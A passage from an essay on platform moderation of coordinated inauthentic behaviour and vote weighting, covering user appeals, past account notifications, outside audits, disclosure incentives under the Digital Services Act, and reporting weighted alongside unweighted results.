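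People whose input is given less weight also need to be told, and to be able to appeal. Giglietto, Graham and Righetti (2026) warn in *Navigating Coordination and Inauthentic Behaviour* that false positives and opaque enforcement can silence activism. In the invented example where 49 of 67 flagged clusters were honest, appeals could in principle clear all 49, but only if their members knew about the flag. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to give users reasons for removing or demoting their content, and to handle complaints. It is less clear whether this would cover giving less weight to a rating that nobody else sees.

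In January 2018, Twitter said it had notified about 1.4 million people who might have interacted with the Russian accounts, and Facebook and Tumblr also told users about such contact. The companies soon stopped. According to François and douek, no published account explains whether the notices were impractical, confused users or failed for some other reason.

Outside checks have a better record. Facebook opened its investigation of the Turning Point network after the Washington Post's reporting. In February 2019, Twitter admitted that it had wrongly connected 228 accounts to Russia. It now associated them with Venezuela, and its head of site integrity credited an independent researcher with noticing the inconsistency. De la Fuente and colleagues found a median delay of more than 15 hours between a misleading post and a helpful note, and they report that public criticism of such delays led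 X to announce a trial of a new scoring method in November 2025. These individual successes don't show how many errors nobody caught.

Voluntary disclosure also exposes companies to criticism. Critics asked Facebook and Twitter why they hadn't acted sooner against the Turning Point network, but Google, which didn't disclose whether it had investigated, escaped criticism. A company that wants to avoid criticism therefore has a reason to publish less. Compulsory audits would remove some of the advantage of staying silent, and the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to pay for an independent audit each year.

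Finally, an aggregator can report the weighted and unweighted results side by side. For the tenants' union, it would publish 600 to 400 at full weight and 375 to 400 at a quarter weight, so anyone could see that the discount changed the winner. The European Commission similarly reported campaign replies separately from others. The two figures also need an explanation. The IMDb user could see both the plain mean and the published score, but was still angry because the site didn't explain the difference. An AI developer can't reduce a model to two totals, but it could list the prompts on which its weighting reversed the preferred answer, starting with those about the developer.
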